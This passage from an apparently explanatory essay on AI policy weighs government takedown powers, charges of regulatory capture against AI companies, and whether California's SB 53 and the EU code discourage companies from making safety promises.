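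Anthropic had reason to worry that the government would abuse its power. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and in June the government used export controls against the company's latest models. Mowshowitz accepts that abuse is possible, but argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards.

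If a judge needs two weeks to decide, Anthropic's draft would leave a dangerous model available in the meantime, whereas Mowshowitz's approach might keep a safe one off the market. A company can usually recover from two weeks of lost sales, which favours acting before the ruling when the suspected danger is catastrophic. A quick hearing afterwards would limit the damage from a mistaken or vindictive order.

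### The charge of regulatory capture

When AI companies ask for binding rules, even some people who favour regulation suspect regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A rule that slowed every company equally could help Anthropic keep its lead. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

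In the companies' defence, the rules would bind them too. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could withdraw Anthropic's models. The state laws that Anthropic supported also put little burden on start-ups. And a rule can protect the public even when a company gains from it. For example, a requirement to install the $3 monitor would protect strangers whether or not the company that proposed it already had one.

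It is more useful to judge each clause by who would benefit. Mandatory testing would impose costs on Anthropic as well as its rivals. The clauses that safety advocates disliked in the leaked bill would reduce the burden on every large developer by allowing lenient evaluators and removing stricter state laws. These clauses fit the accusation of regulatory capture better than the call for testing does.

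### Whether companies promise less

Making promises enforceable may discourage companies from making them. Suppose a developer intends to install the monitor but sees a one in ten chance of having to ship without it. Under a purely voluntary system, the developer loses little by promising the monitor anyway. Under SB 53, breaking that promise could lead to a lawsuit, whereas a framework that says the company "may consider" a monitor carries almost no legal risk.

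The clearest evidence that a link to law can deter companies from signing voluntary commitments comes from Europe. Meta joined the White House and Seoul pledges, which had no legal force, but refused to sign the EU code, partly because of legal uncertainty. xAI signed only one chapter of the code. However, both companies may just have disliked the code's content, since Meta also argued that it went further than the law.

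The evidence from California is less clear. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it gave reasons other than the law, including competition. xAI removed specific thresholds from its framework in August 2025, when the bill was before the legislature but Newsom had not yet signed it. By contrast, five leading companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though a longer document can still contain weaker promises.

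Researchers could test this by applying SaferAI's 65 criteria to each company's frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect, and checking whether the companies had changed "will" to "may". They would also need to compare these companies with developers the law doesn't cover, because competition could have weakened everyone's promises at the same time.

A company that writes its own framework can escape a duty by leaving it out. Legislators can reduce this problem by deciding what a framework must contain. A company can refuse to sign the EU code, but it cannot weaken the text, and it still has to show the Commission how it meets the AI Act's requirements. California could set similar minimum requirements for frameworks.
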